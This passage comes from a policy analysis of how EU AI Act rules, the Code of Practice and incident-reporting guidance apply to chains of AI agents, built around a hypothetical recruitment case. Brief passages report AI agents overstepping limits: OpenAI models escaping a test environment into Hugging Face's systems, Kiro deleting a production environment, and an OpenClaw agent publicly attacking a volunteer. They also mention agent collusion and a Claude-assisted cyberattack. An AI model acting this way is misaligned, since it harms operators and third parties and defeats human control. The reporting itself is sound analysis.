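The Code only partly settles who is responsible. M must ensure that all systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and it must consider interactions with other AI systems as a source of these risks. If M's model readily colludes with other agents and this creates a systemic risk, M has to act. Responsibility is much less clear when the risk comes from a combination of models. Suppose agents built on M's model and on a competitor's model push up each other's prices, although neither model shows a tendency to collude in tests. Each provider can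 argue that the risk does not stem from its own model. The Code encourages providers to share evaluation methods but has no rule for dividing the work between them.

The criticism is fully justified where it concerns the content of the duty. Measure 5.1 lists three kinds of technique a provider can use to protect agents from each other, but gives no indication of how much protection is enough.

There is still little evidence about these risks. Nugteren cites the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when one sell order set off reactions among trading programs that wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, although no individual program malfunctioned. Prices soon recovered. The crash shows that programs can do damage together even when each works properly, but these were conventional programs in a closely connected market, so it is weak evidence of how often language-model agents would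 do the same. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, cite simulations in which language models shared fisheries, pasture and clean water and used them up faster. These simulations are closer to today's agents, but their settings were artificial. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), a taxonomy of such risks, relies on imagined scenarios and describes research on the subject as only beginning. M must still estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The Code allows a rough judgement such as "moderate", which is probably the most M can offer here.

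Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues (2025) take a wider view of the dangers in *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI*, a brief from the ACM Europe committee. They argue that agents can change unpredictably, interact with one another and escape meaningful human control, and that the Act only partly addresses these dangers. They also list job losses, market concentration, emotional dependence on artificial companions and the use of natural resources. They want lawmakers to replace static product regulation with "dynamic governance", which ACM says includes controls that work while an agent is operating.

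"Systemic" has a broader meaning in the brief than in the Act. Emotional dependence on a companion agent may harm many people, but a fairly simple model can cause it, so it may not be specific to the most advanced models, in which case Chapter V would not cover it as a systemic risk. The description of the law as static fits the conformity assessment for high-risk systems better than it fits the Code. Under the Code, M must keep assessing its model and normally give the AI Office a new report on its most capable models every six months. But the Code binds only the few companies that have such models and choose to follow it.

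Faroldi (2026) raises a more theoretical objection in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*. He argues that the Act assumes a defined purpose, a limited range of foreseeable misuse and a manageable spread of possible harms, and that all three assumptions fail for agents. He thinks the rules on GPAI models partly acknowledge the difficulty but have the same weaknesses. His argument is only partly right about purpose, because Chapter V applies to M whatever its customers intend to do with the model. It is more convincing about foreseeability, on which the Code relies repeatedly.

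### The case for acting at the model

Gardhouse and colleagues consider some risks easier to deal with in the model than in each product. If a model can reproduce sensitive training data or generate prohibited content, for example, M can correct this once, which spares V, S and every other vendor from building overlapping safeguards.

A model provider may also recognise misuse that others would probably miss. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a state-linked group used Claude to carry out separate tasks that looked harmless and did not reveal their purpose. A company that supplied a tool for one of these tasks would have had little chance of recognising the plan, whereas a model provider that compares many requests from the same customer has a better chance.

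This approach is limited because M cannot foresee every tool and setting. Under the Code, M must explain its assumptions about how others will build the model into AI systems, but V has no general duty to tell M what it has built. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that companies have to keep refining their risk management after release.

Hacker and Holweg would direct more oversight to the orchestration layer for a similar reason. The two approaches are compatible, since M can train its model to refuse to help with an attack, while only V can stop its orchestrator from sending CVs to an unknown agent. Nannini and colleagues think the Act already addresses the special risks of agents in principle. Their view fits the division between M and V reasonably well, but it fits less well when neither can see the harm alone.

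### One incident and four companies

Suppose the earlier problem with career breaks occurs on a large scale. V's orchestrator, which runs on M's model, cuts the explanations for the breaks from CVs, and S's agent ranks the applicants lower. Over six months, E's supermarkets in three EU countries reject hundreds of qualified women who had taken time off to care for children.

Under Article 3(49), an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights can be a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would require a report only when the infringement significantly interferes with such rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. E's case is less direct because the agents never considered gender, but EU equality law also covers rules that put women at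 a particular disadvantage without good reason. A single rejection would not meet the draft's threshold, but hundreds probably would.

| Company | Legal basis | Recipient | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, the deployer | Article 26(5) | V first, then any importer or distributor and the national authority | 24 hours after identifying the incident, under the draft |
| V, provider of the product | Article 73 | Authorities of the countries where the incident occurred | 15 days, or 2 days for a widespread infringement |
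| S, provider of the ranking agent | Article 73, if its agent contributed | The same authorities | The same |
| M, provider of the model | Article 55(1)(c) and Commitment 9 of the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 15 days after learning that its model was involved |

E may be the first to notice an incident but might know only V. If V does not answer within 24 hours, the draft treats V as unreachable, and E takes over the provider's reporting duties. The draft does not explain how E should find S.

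V normally has 15 days to report. It could have only two if the rejections are a "widespread infringement", which includes one company engaging in the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at the same time. The European Commission's examples of the collective interests at stake are public health, the environment and democratic institutions, so it is uncertain whether equal access to jobs counts. V can submit an incomplete first report to meet the deadline.

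S has the same duty as V but may know nothing about the incident, because it sees only shortened CVs and never learns whom E invites. M is in a similar position. The Code requires M to search news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to tell vendors and users how they can report incidents. M's report must describe the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in it. M must later add a root-cause analysis that covers the model's inputs and outputs. It must also update the report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and submit a final version within 60 days of resolving it.

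Not all of these duties apply yet. Article 73 is outside Chapter III, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a recruitment agent high-risk start in December 2027. If E's case happened today, M would probably be the only one of the four required to report it.

### How to show what caused the harm

Under Article 73(2), V must report if there is a reasonable likelihood of a causal link between its product and the harm. The European Commission's draft uses a "but for" test, under which an incident caused the harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The cause can be indirect, as when a doctor relies on a system's wrong analysis and harms a patient.

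This test can identify more than one cause. S's agent would have ranked the women normally if V's orchestrator had kept the explanations, or if the agent itself had ignored gaps. Both systems therefore contributed, and both V and S would have to report if they knew the facts.

The test works badly when either of two faults would have caused the harm on its own. Suppose V's product invites only applicants whom two independent ranking agents both recommend, and both agents reject people with career breaks. If one agent had worked properly, the other would still have excluded the same women. Under a strict reading of the test, neither agent caused the harm. An authority could avoid this result by assessing V's product as a whole, because it would have invited the women if it had worked properly. This solution works only if one company is the provider of the whole chain.

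S may also try to rely on paragraph 14 of the draft, which excludes incidents that result from wrong or unexpected use and unexpected errors by a system's users. S could argue that it never expected a customer to remove part of a CV. V could reply that the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, and that the draft covers such misuse. S's argument would be stronger if its instructions had required complete CVs.

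Even with good records, it is hard to identify which agent caused a failure. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were uncertain about 15 to 30% of them. Newer models may do better. Nugteren concludes that providers cannot reasonably diagnose such failures alone. They can still meet the reporting duty, because it starts well before anyone has a full diagnosis.

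V must also preserve evidence. Under Article 73(6), until a provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission gives software updates and changes to log files as examples. By the same reasoning, the rule should also cover an agent's stored memory and the instructions it gave to temporary subagents. But if S has not heard about the incident, it might update its ranking agent the next day and make the original rankings impossible to reproduce.

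### Criticism of the draft guidance

The European Commission consulted on the draft until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. The main criticism of the draft's treatment of agents is an article by Fernández Ashman and two colleagues. Two of the three work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies how AI systems interact. One of them, Marta Bieńkiewicz, also reviewed Nugteren's brief, and Nugteren cites the article, so the similar conclusions of the brief and the article are not independent.

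They first object that the draft assumes a single system behind each incident. The "but for" test and the rule on indirect causes leave more room for incidents involving several systems than this suggests. Their argument about the wording is stronger than they present it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of an AI incident, which the European Commission quotes in a footnote, refers to "one or more AI systems", while the Act refers to "an AI system". The Commission wants to align its approach with the OECD's and could easily add an example with several agents.

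Their second objection concerns harm that builds up from many small events. They think the cyberattack reported by Anthropic would not clearly be reportable under the draft, because no single task caused the damage. But the draft leaves incidents involving GPAI models with systemic risk to Article 55 and the Code. Under the Code, a model provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that its model led to, directly or indirectly, however many steps the attack took. The gap is more serious for agents built on smaller models, whose providers have no such duty.

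Some of their other examples would mainly fall under different laws. In one, false data spreads through AI systems in a power grid and causes outages. Under Article 73(9), when equivalent EU reporting rules already cover a high-risk use in Annex III, the AI Act requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission applies this to electricity, so operators would report the outage itself under EU rules on critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. Those reports may not explain how the AI systems influenced one another.

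The draft also gives users, researchers and civil society no way to report an incident. Nugteren makes the same criticism and notes that outsiders may be the first to see a pattern across several companies' products. Article 85 of the Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about an infringement. That would help a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination, but would be less useful to a researcher who finds that several lawful agents cause harm together.

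Like the Commission's guidelines on classification, these guidelines only interpret the Act, so Fernández Ashman and colleagues are wrong to call them legally binding from August 2026. Gaps in them still matter because authorities are likely to follow the guidelines.

### National authorities and the AI Office

National market surveillance authorities supervise V, S and E, while the AI Office supervises M. Under Article 75a, which the Omnibus introduced, the AI Office generally also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model. If M sold its own recruitment agent, the AI Office would check both the model and the agent.

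Two agents that do the same work can thus have different supervisors. This makes sense for M's agent, because one authority can examine the model and the product together, but less sense when an orchestrator uses several models. For example, M's agent might plan with M's own model but pass simple tasks to a cheaper one from another company. The agent would probably still count as built on M's model, but this becomes doubtful if the other model handles most of the tasks. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this uncertainty about jurisdiction could delay action.

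In E's case, Nugteren points out that M's report goes to the AI Office and V's to national authorities, and that each provider can describe only what appears in its own logs. She concludes that no single authority receives a complete picture. The Commission has a fuller picture than she allows, because the AI Office is part of it and national authorities must notify it immediately of every serious incident. But a notification is not a full set of logs, and someone at the Commission would still have to notice that M's report and three national notifications concern the same rejected applicants.

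Under the draft, national authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, they must also inform the bodies that protect those rights. Seven days is very little time to investigate a chain of agents from several companies, so the first measure may be to stop E from using the product.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information from model providers and access or recall their models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

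Stan connects these powers with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. She calls it the first documented case of its kind and stresses that it happened only days before the powers took effect. She is a journalist commenting on the timing, not analysing whether OpenAI breached the Act. The Commission appears not to have said publicly how it applies the Act to the incident.

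The AI Office unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for a provider's team to evaluate most systemic risks. At that pace, a single team examining the four compulsory risks one after another would need about 80 business days, or almost four months, for one model. The unit can work on several risks at once, and the Commission may appoint independent experts, but the unit could hardly repeat every provider's tests.

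National authorities, by contrast, will have to supervise many more products, most of them from companies that do not train their own models. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that supervising agents requires deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide. An authority that receives V's report would need, within the first seven days, people who can read an orchestrator's logs and repeat its calls to S's agent.

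## Proposals for guidance, standards, codes and changes to the law

Analysts' proposals range from adding a few worked examples to the Commission's non-binding guidelines to amending the AI Act to add a new chapter. How much each could achieve depends on its legal instrument. As before, M supplies the language model, V sells the recruitment agent, S supplies a ranking agent under its own brand, and E, the supermarket chain, hires staff with V's product.

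### Commission guidelines

The FAQ on the Commission's help site has the least legal weight. In its entry on agents, the Commission writes only that the AI Office will consider strategies for their risks "if need be". The Office has also invited tenders for technical help with AI safety, including one lot on evaluating the safety and security of agents. That work could give the Office better tests, but it would not clarify the duties of V or E.

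Formal guidelines carry more weight. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on implementing the Act in practice, including Articles 8 to 15, Article 25, substantial modification and the definition of an AI system. The list begins with "in particular", so the Commission may also explain other terms, such as "provider" and "deployer". It can do so without a vote in Parliament or the Council, and can update its guidelines on its own initiative.

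Guidelines are the quickest way to clarify roles in agent chains. Worked examples could show when one party uses another's agent "under its authority" and how much a party can configure an agent before it has "developed" a system of its own. Nugteren also asks for guidance on when continuous learning becomes a substantial modification, because the Act's definition treats modifications as separate events.

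Guidelines can only explain the words of the Act. A guideline that treated whoever runs an orchestrator as the provider of every agent the orchestrator calls would contradict Article 3(3), under which a company that sells an agent under its own name is that agent's provider. The Commission also could not use guidelines to impose new duties on the supplier of a calendar or a PDF converter.

Hacker and Holweg want deployers of autonomous agents in high-risk uses to follow a fixed oversight protocol. It would set minimum intervals between reviews, define what each review covers and require a written record of the results. They would add it to the monitoring and log-keeping duties in Article 26(5) and (6), through new rules or guidance. Guidance could recommend, for example, that a deployer check its agent's rejections every day, but only a new rule could require it.

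The Act's current text could also produce much the same result. V must describe oversight measures in its instructions, which E must follow. If guidelines on Articles 13 and 14 advised providers to specify review intervals, any interval V specified would bind E. But V would choose the interval, and it has a commercial reason to choose a long one.

Nugteren makes nine recommendations for the Commission to carry out through guidance, standards and a stronger AI Office. She wants providers to test how their agents behave under competitive pressure, with conflicting instructions, and alongside systems that pursue different goals. For high-risk systems, such testing has a good basis in the Act, since Article 9 covers foreseeable risks and Article 72(2) covers interactions with other AI systems.

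Her proposal on transparency has a weaker basis. She wants the Commission to clarify that Article 50 requires disclosure when several agents contribute to an output. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI system, so the Commission would be adding a duty. A job applicant would also learn little from being told that four agents had processed their CV, unless the notice explained what each agent had done.

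Nugteren wants guidance on when companies involved in the same incident should investigate it together, how much they should share and what the AI Office should coordinate. She suggests voluntary pilots to work out what investigators could publish afterwards. Guidance could encourage S to show V its logs, but it could not create a general duty to share logs with other companies. She also wants users, researchers and civil society to be able to notify the AI Office of suspected incidents. The Office could set up an online form for this without a change in the law, although it would have no duty to investigate what people submit.

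### The Code of Practice and reports that interpret it

Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice for GPAI model providers and can support revisions to the codes. Providers lead the drafting, with support from civil society, academics and companies that build on the models. More than a thousand participants contributed to the 2025 Code over nine months.

Twenty-four providers have signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused and publicly opposes the Code as a whole, not the passages on agents in particular. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate their compliance in another way. A revised Code could add commitments for M if M signs it, but not for V, S or E.

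Gardhouse and Oueslati prefer guidance from the AI Office for providers of models with systemic risk, because their duties already apply but remain vague. They put three questions to the Office:

1. What must a risk assessment cover when others may foreseeably build the model into agents?
2. What safeguards against loss of control are sufficient for agents?
3. How should model providers address risks that arise only when agents interact?

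The Code partly resolves the question about foreseeable agents, because it requires M's tests to reflect planned products and known uses of similar models. Guidance could add that every provider should test its model with a standard set of tools, such as email, a web browser and a payment service. To address loss of control, the Office could describe oversight protocols or emergency stops for agents, which the Code does not do. M cannot install a stop button in V's product, so the guidance would also have to explain what M should expect of V.

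Interaction between agents is the hardest of the three subjects, but Article 55(1)(b) gives the Office more scope to address it than the Code suggests. The article covers systemic risks that may stem from the "use" of a model, as well as from its development and release. If agents built on two companies' models damage a market together, the risk arguably stems from the use of both models. The Office could therefore expect each provider to investigate such risks, even when neither model behaves badly when tested alone.

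The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets Commitment 8, which requires a provider to divide responsibility for managing systemic risk among its own staff and governing bodies. The four responsibilities are overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Despite its title, the report does not address how M and V should divide responsibility.

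Its method would nevertheless suit the Code's passages on agents. The report interprets the wording, context and purpose of each measure, compares the measure with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the result into a checklist. A similar report on the Code's example of "safe ecosystems of AI agents" could explain when M needs such safeguards and what they should achieve. That report would not bind M, but M would find it harder to claim that it did not know what the Office expected.

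### Harmonised standards and common specifications

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the harmonised standards for high-risk systems at the Commission's request, through a joint committee called JTC 21. Most of the committee's members come from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but many lack the resources or do not know that they can.

A cited standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. A company may also prove compliance without following the standard. V can use a standard to work out how to test the recruitment agent, but not to determine whether V or E is the provider.

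Nannini and colleagues list seven main drafts. The last column below lists questions about agents in each area, not the content of the drafts.

| Draft | Subject | Question for agents |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | How does V control the agent's behaviour after release? |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | How do autonomy and adaptation change the risks? |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logs, transparency and human oversight | Which steps in a long task need a person's approval? |
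| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | What counts as a correct result in an open-ended task? |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Where should software enforce the agent's permissions? |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | How should V treat data the agent collects at work? |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | How can V find bias that develops during use? |

By early 2026, only the draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote, and they aim to finish by the end of 2026. The Commission must then decide whether to cite them. It appears not to have cited any standards for the Act by early October.

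The Future Society's 2025 report predicted that the standards would probably not fully address the risks of agents. Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic, because they read the drafts as covering agents within each standard's subject. They also note that two important sources on attacks against agents, a survey by Kim and colleagues and a threat list from the security organisation OWASP, appeared after the cybersecurity standard's drafting cycle, so the working documents did not yet reflect their findings.

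The cybersecurity standard could therefore be out of date by the time it is published. If it does not cover a particular attack, V cannot rely on the presumption for that part of its security. V would have to consult newer research and justify its own safeguards, which the standard is supposed to make unnecessary.

Gardhouse and Oueslati ask the Commission to ensure that the committee addresses three subjects first: human oversight of autonomous agents, data management for agents that keep collecting personal data, and accuracy, consistency and robustness in open-ended tasks.

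Human oversight is well suited to a standard. The standard could sort an agent's actions by how easily someone can reverse them and require approval before irreversible ones. It could also describe how to test whether recruiters still notice mistakes after approving a hundred emails in a row.

A standard can solve only part of the data problem, because Article 10 does not normally cover the CVs that V's agent reads when in use. Data protection authorities would have to address much of the rest under the GDPR.

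For open-ended tasks, the committee could require providers to break each task into parts they can measure and state which choices a person has to make. The supporting standards that Nannini and colleagues list cover logging, language processing, computer vision and common machine-learning tasks such as classification. None specifically covers measuring a long task that an agent completes with several tools, so new work on this would be useful.

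Nugteren also wants standards for communication between agents, with identifiers that other systems can verify, authentication, and logs that work across companies. These would help an investigator establish that S's agent took part in a decision, but not whether E or V was its deployer, which is a legal question. She recommends pilots first, as she does for agent certificates.

Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt common specifications if, for example, the standards bodies miss a deadline or their standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. It can do so only if no harmonised standard covering the requirements has been cited in the Official Journal and it expects no such citation within a reasonable period. The Commission adopts the specifications through an implementing act, a binding measure on which representatives of the member states vote. A provider that departs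 from the specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

The main analyses do not propose common specifications for agents, and the conditions for adopting them would be difficult to meet soon. The standards are late, but the standards bodies still plan to deliver them. If the Commission cited standards that covered Article 14 in general but barely mentioned agents, it would be harder to argue that Article 14 lacked a standard. The Commission therefore has more influence over how the draft standards cover agents before it cites them than afterwards.

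### Delegated acts

A delegated act lets the Commission change specified parts of the law without a full legislative procedure. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU allows such acts to alter only "non-essential" elements of a law. Article 97 of the AI Act lets Parliament or the Council block a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

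| Provision | What the Commission can change | Possible use for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(6) and (7) | Conditions of the exemption for minor tasks | Exclude certain parts of agent chains from the exemption |
| Article 7 | High-risk uses within the eight areas of Annex III | Add tasks that agents now perform |
| Article 11(3) | Technical documentation under Annex IV | Require records of an agent's tools, permissions and memory |
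| Articles 51(3) and 52(4) | Thresholds and criteria for systemic risk | Cover smaller models with highly autonomous capabilities |
| Article 53(6) | Model documentation under Annexes XI and XII | Require information about the model's behaviour in agents |

None of these powers extends to Article 3 or Article 25(1), so the Commission cannot use a delegated act to redefine a provider or add another way of becoming one. The definitions of the parties that bear the law's duties are also hard to describe as non-essential. The European Parliament and Council added another power in the Omnibus to limit duties under the AI Act where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection, but it does not let the Commission create duties for agents.

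Nugteren wants the Commission to consider adding agents above certain thresholds of autonomy or capability to Annex III. She builds on the "Risk Jump" proposed by Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo, under which a sufficiently autonomous system would become high-risk in any field. In her version, the Commission would also consider whether an agent can act on its own initiative long after receiving an instruction, and how sensitive its tools are. An agent that only queries a search engine would pose much less risk than one with access to bank accounts.

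The proposal addresses a real gap, but Article 7 does not allow all of it. The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if the use belongs to one of the existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Autonomy is one criterion for judging that risk, but a highly autonomous use must still belong to a listed area. The agent that installs security updates on laptops around the world would probably stay outside Annex III however autonomous it became.

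The Commission could lawfully add specific uses of AI agents to Annex III, one field at a time, if they fall within an area already listed there and it finds the risk serious enough. For example, it could add the use of an agent by an energy supplier to decide which households to disconnect for unpaid bills, because access to essential private services is already an Annex III area. A rule for autonomous agents in every field would need an amendment to the Act itself.

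Changing the thresholds for systemic risk would leave a different gap. Lowering the computation threshold would give more model providers safety duties, but a company that added risky tools to somebody else's small model would still have none under Chapter V. The Commission would be regulating models because this power does not allow it to regulate agents.

The exemption for minor tasks offers less scope for reform. The Commission must delete one of the exemption's conditions if concrete and reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to preserve protection. It could do so if vendors kept using harmless-looking subagents to avoid the high-risk rules, but under its draft classification guidelines linked parts are already assessed together. Evidence from the first years of enforcement would be a better basis for removing the exemption than a hypothetical chain of agents.

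### What an amendment could change

Parliament and the Council can change any part of the Act, usually on a proposal from the Commission. The procedure can be fairly quick. The Omnibus took less than eight months, although the approaching start of the high-risk duties put the legislators under pressure.

Parliament and the Council did not use the Omnibus to rewrite the roles for agents. They left unchanged the definitions of "provider" and "deployer" and the three routes to becoming a provider in Article 25(1). According to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the Omnibus keeps the Act's risk-based approach and mainly changes deadlines and supervisory powers.

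The Omnibus makes the provider's stated purpose more important in deciding whether an AI system is a safety component. Under Recital 7, a system qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. An agent that only improves a machine's efficiency does not qualify merely because it works inside a regulated product. This clarifies the law for the agent's provider, but it conflicts with proposals to classify agents by their autonomy or actual effects.

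According to recital 12, the new ban on AI-generated intimate imagery can cover a system even if its provider never intended to generate such material. The result must be reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. Legislators could adapt this test for general-purpose agents. An office assistant would then be high-risk if people could foreseeably and repeatedly use it to rank applicants and its provider had done little to prevent this. Such a rule would depend less than the present one on how providers advertise their products, but it would bring many more products into Chapter III.

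Hacker and Holweg propose two amendments to Article 25 to close a gap that affects, for example, a doctor who uses a general AI assistant for diagnosis. Article 25(1)(c) makes the doctor a provider only if the new use is high-risk under Article 6. For medical products, this depends on EU device law, and European courts have held that software with several uses is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends a medical use. The assistant's manufacturer intended no medical use, so the doctor may have no provider duties.

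Hacker and Holweg argue that Article 25(1)(c) must override this rule, because that provision would otherwise have almost no effect for products covered by Annex I. They propose clarifying this in guidelines or, preferably, through an amendment. The gap is narrower than they suggest, because a company that turns the assistant into a diagnostic product and sells it under its own name would normally be the manufacturer of a medical device. An amendment is the safer solution for the doctor, because guidelines to the same effect would disregard a condition in Article 6(1).

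They also want the cooperation duties in Article 25(2) to cover model providers. If E turns a general assistant into a recruitment tool, E becomes responsible for data governance but may know nothing about how M trained the model. Three months after their paper, the Omnibus met part of this request by adding AI models to the supplies that require a written agreement under Article 25(4). Article 25(2) still covers only the original provider of the system, so E has no equivalent claim to cooperation from M.

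A more ambitious amendment could make one company responsible for an entire agent chain. The think tank interface cites British law on autonomous vehicles as an example of how lawmakers have dealt with autonomous technology. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a designated company is responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. An equivalent rule could make V responsible for the whole recruitment chain, even when it calls other companies' agents. This rule would work less well if E assembled the chain or if the agents interacted by chance, because nobody would have submitted the combination for authorisation.

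Recent laws in California and New York instead place their main duties on large developers of advanced AI. This avoids the need to determine each agent's intended purpose, but it can miss a small company that gives a capable agent dangerous permissions. It also would not settle the roles of V and E.

The next opportunities to change the Act are the reviews under Article 112. The Commission must consider every year whether to change Annex III or the prohibitions. Under the 2024 timetable, it must report by August 2028 on whether Annex III needs new areas, and by August 2029 on the Act as a whole. It can propose amendments earlier, but the high-risk rules for recruitment start only in December 2027, so it will have less than a year of experience with them when the 2028 report is due.

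More staff at the AI Office could help without changing anyone's duties. Nugteren wants the Office to build specialist knowledge of interacting agents and cooperate with competition authorities and other regulators. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code proposed 100 staff for the unit that enforces the model rules and 200 for implementing the whole Act. Recital 29 of the Omnibus calls for enough permanent experts at the Office but doesn't give a number. The Omnibus also lets the Office open a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test systems under supervision. This sandbox is limited to systems the Office supervises, so V and S would probably have to test their combined product in a national one.

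### Whether agents need rules of their own

Hacker and Holweg make the most detailed case for agent-specific rules, sketching a regime for base agents that they do not yet recommend. Under it, the company that assembles a base agent would have duties similar to those of model providers, adapted to the agent's tools, the limits of its autonomy and the consequences of long sequences of actions.

Gardhouse and Oueslati report an incident that illustrates the gap Hacker and Holweg see in the rules on scaffolding. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. A better model might have acted differently, but software that blocked the deletion would have prevented the damage regardless of the model's output.

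Hacker and Holweg object to a separate regime mainly because, they argue, Chapter V already covers most of the risk. They add that a company whose changes create significant new risks may already become a model provider, even if those changes use less than the threshold of one third of the original training computation. They concede that this is uncertain, because the new risks may come from the system and not the model. Chapter V offers little help with risks that come from the system, such as those created by giving an agent too much access.

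Their argument about the burden on small companies is stronger, because a third set of duties would require these companies to decide whether their product was a model, a system or a base agent. The other laws they rely on, including the NIS 2 Directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, would not prevent every harmful action but do weaken the claim that agents outside the high-risk class are unregulated.

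Another incident that Gardhouse and Oueslati report shows how hard a separate regime could be to enforce. In February 2026, an agent using the software OpenClaw published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Under a base-agent regime, the same dispute about roles would return, because an authority would have to decide whether the developer of OpenClaw or the person who had configured and started the agent was responsible.

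Hacker and Holweg called base agents "more theoretical than empirically grounded" in April 2026. They expect the case for new rules to strengthen as agents combine several models, keep long-term memories and gain more direct access to outside systems. At a minimum, they want the Commission's guidelines and the standards to address agents explicitly. Nugteren makes similar demands, as do Gardhouse and Oueslati, so this step has broad support even among analysts who disagree about amending the Act.

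### Contract law

Hacker and Holweg also propose EU rules for contracts that agents conclude, possibly as an optional regime. A contract would not be invalid merely because no person had reviewed the agent's action, and the agent's declarations would normally bind the company using the agent.

A statutory list would exclude some transactions or require extra safeguards for them. It could cover the sale of a company's core assets, changes to its corporate structure and commitments above a set value, such as €1 million. This would limit the damage if someone manipulated an agent through prompt injection.

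For other transactions, a "traffic light" would show the other party how much authority the agent has, and other agents would get the same information in machine-readable form. V's agent might have authority to arrange interviews but not to promise a salary. If it promised one anyway, the promise would not bind E, because the applicant could have seen the limit. The system would help people who deal with agents, but it would not affect who is the provider or deployer under the AI Act.

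### Where the proposals stand

| Problem | Instrument | Proposer | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear roles in agent chains | Guidelines under Article 96 | Hacker and Holweg ask for general clarification | Guidelines on Article 25 outstanding |
| Continuous learning as a substantial modification | Guidelines under Article 96 | Nugteren | In preparation, no published draft found |
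| Foreseeable use in agents, loss of control and interaction | AI Office guidance | Gardhouse and Oueslati | The Code gives partial answers |
| Oversight, data and performance of agents | Harmonised standards | Gardhouse and Oueslati | Drafts due by the end of 2026 |
| Identifying agents across companies | Standards after pilots | Nugteren | Early technical work |
| Joint investigations and reports from outsiders | Guidance and AI Office procedures | Nugteren | Proposal |
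| High autonomy outside the listed uses | Delegated act within existing areas, otherwise an amendment | Nugteren, drawing on Yousefi and colleagues | Proposal |
| Fixed oversight schedules for deployers | Guidelines or an amendment | Hacker and Holweg | Proposal |
| General agents used for medical purposes | Preferably an amendment | Hacker and Holweg | Proposal |
| Cooperation from model providers | Amendment of Article 25(2) | Hacker and Holweg | Partly met by the Omnibus through Article 25(4) |
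| Risks of base agents | New chapter of the Act | Hacker and Holweg discuss it but see no urgency | Possible subject for the Article 112 reviews |
| Limits on contracts that agents conclude | Separate EU contract rules | Hacker and Holweg | Proposal |
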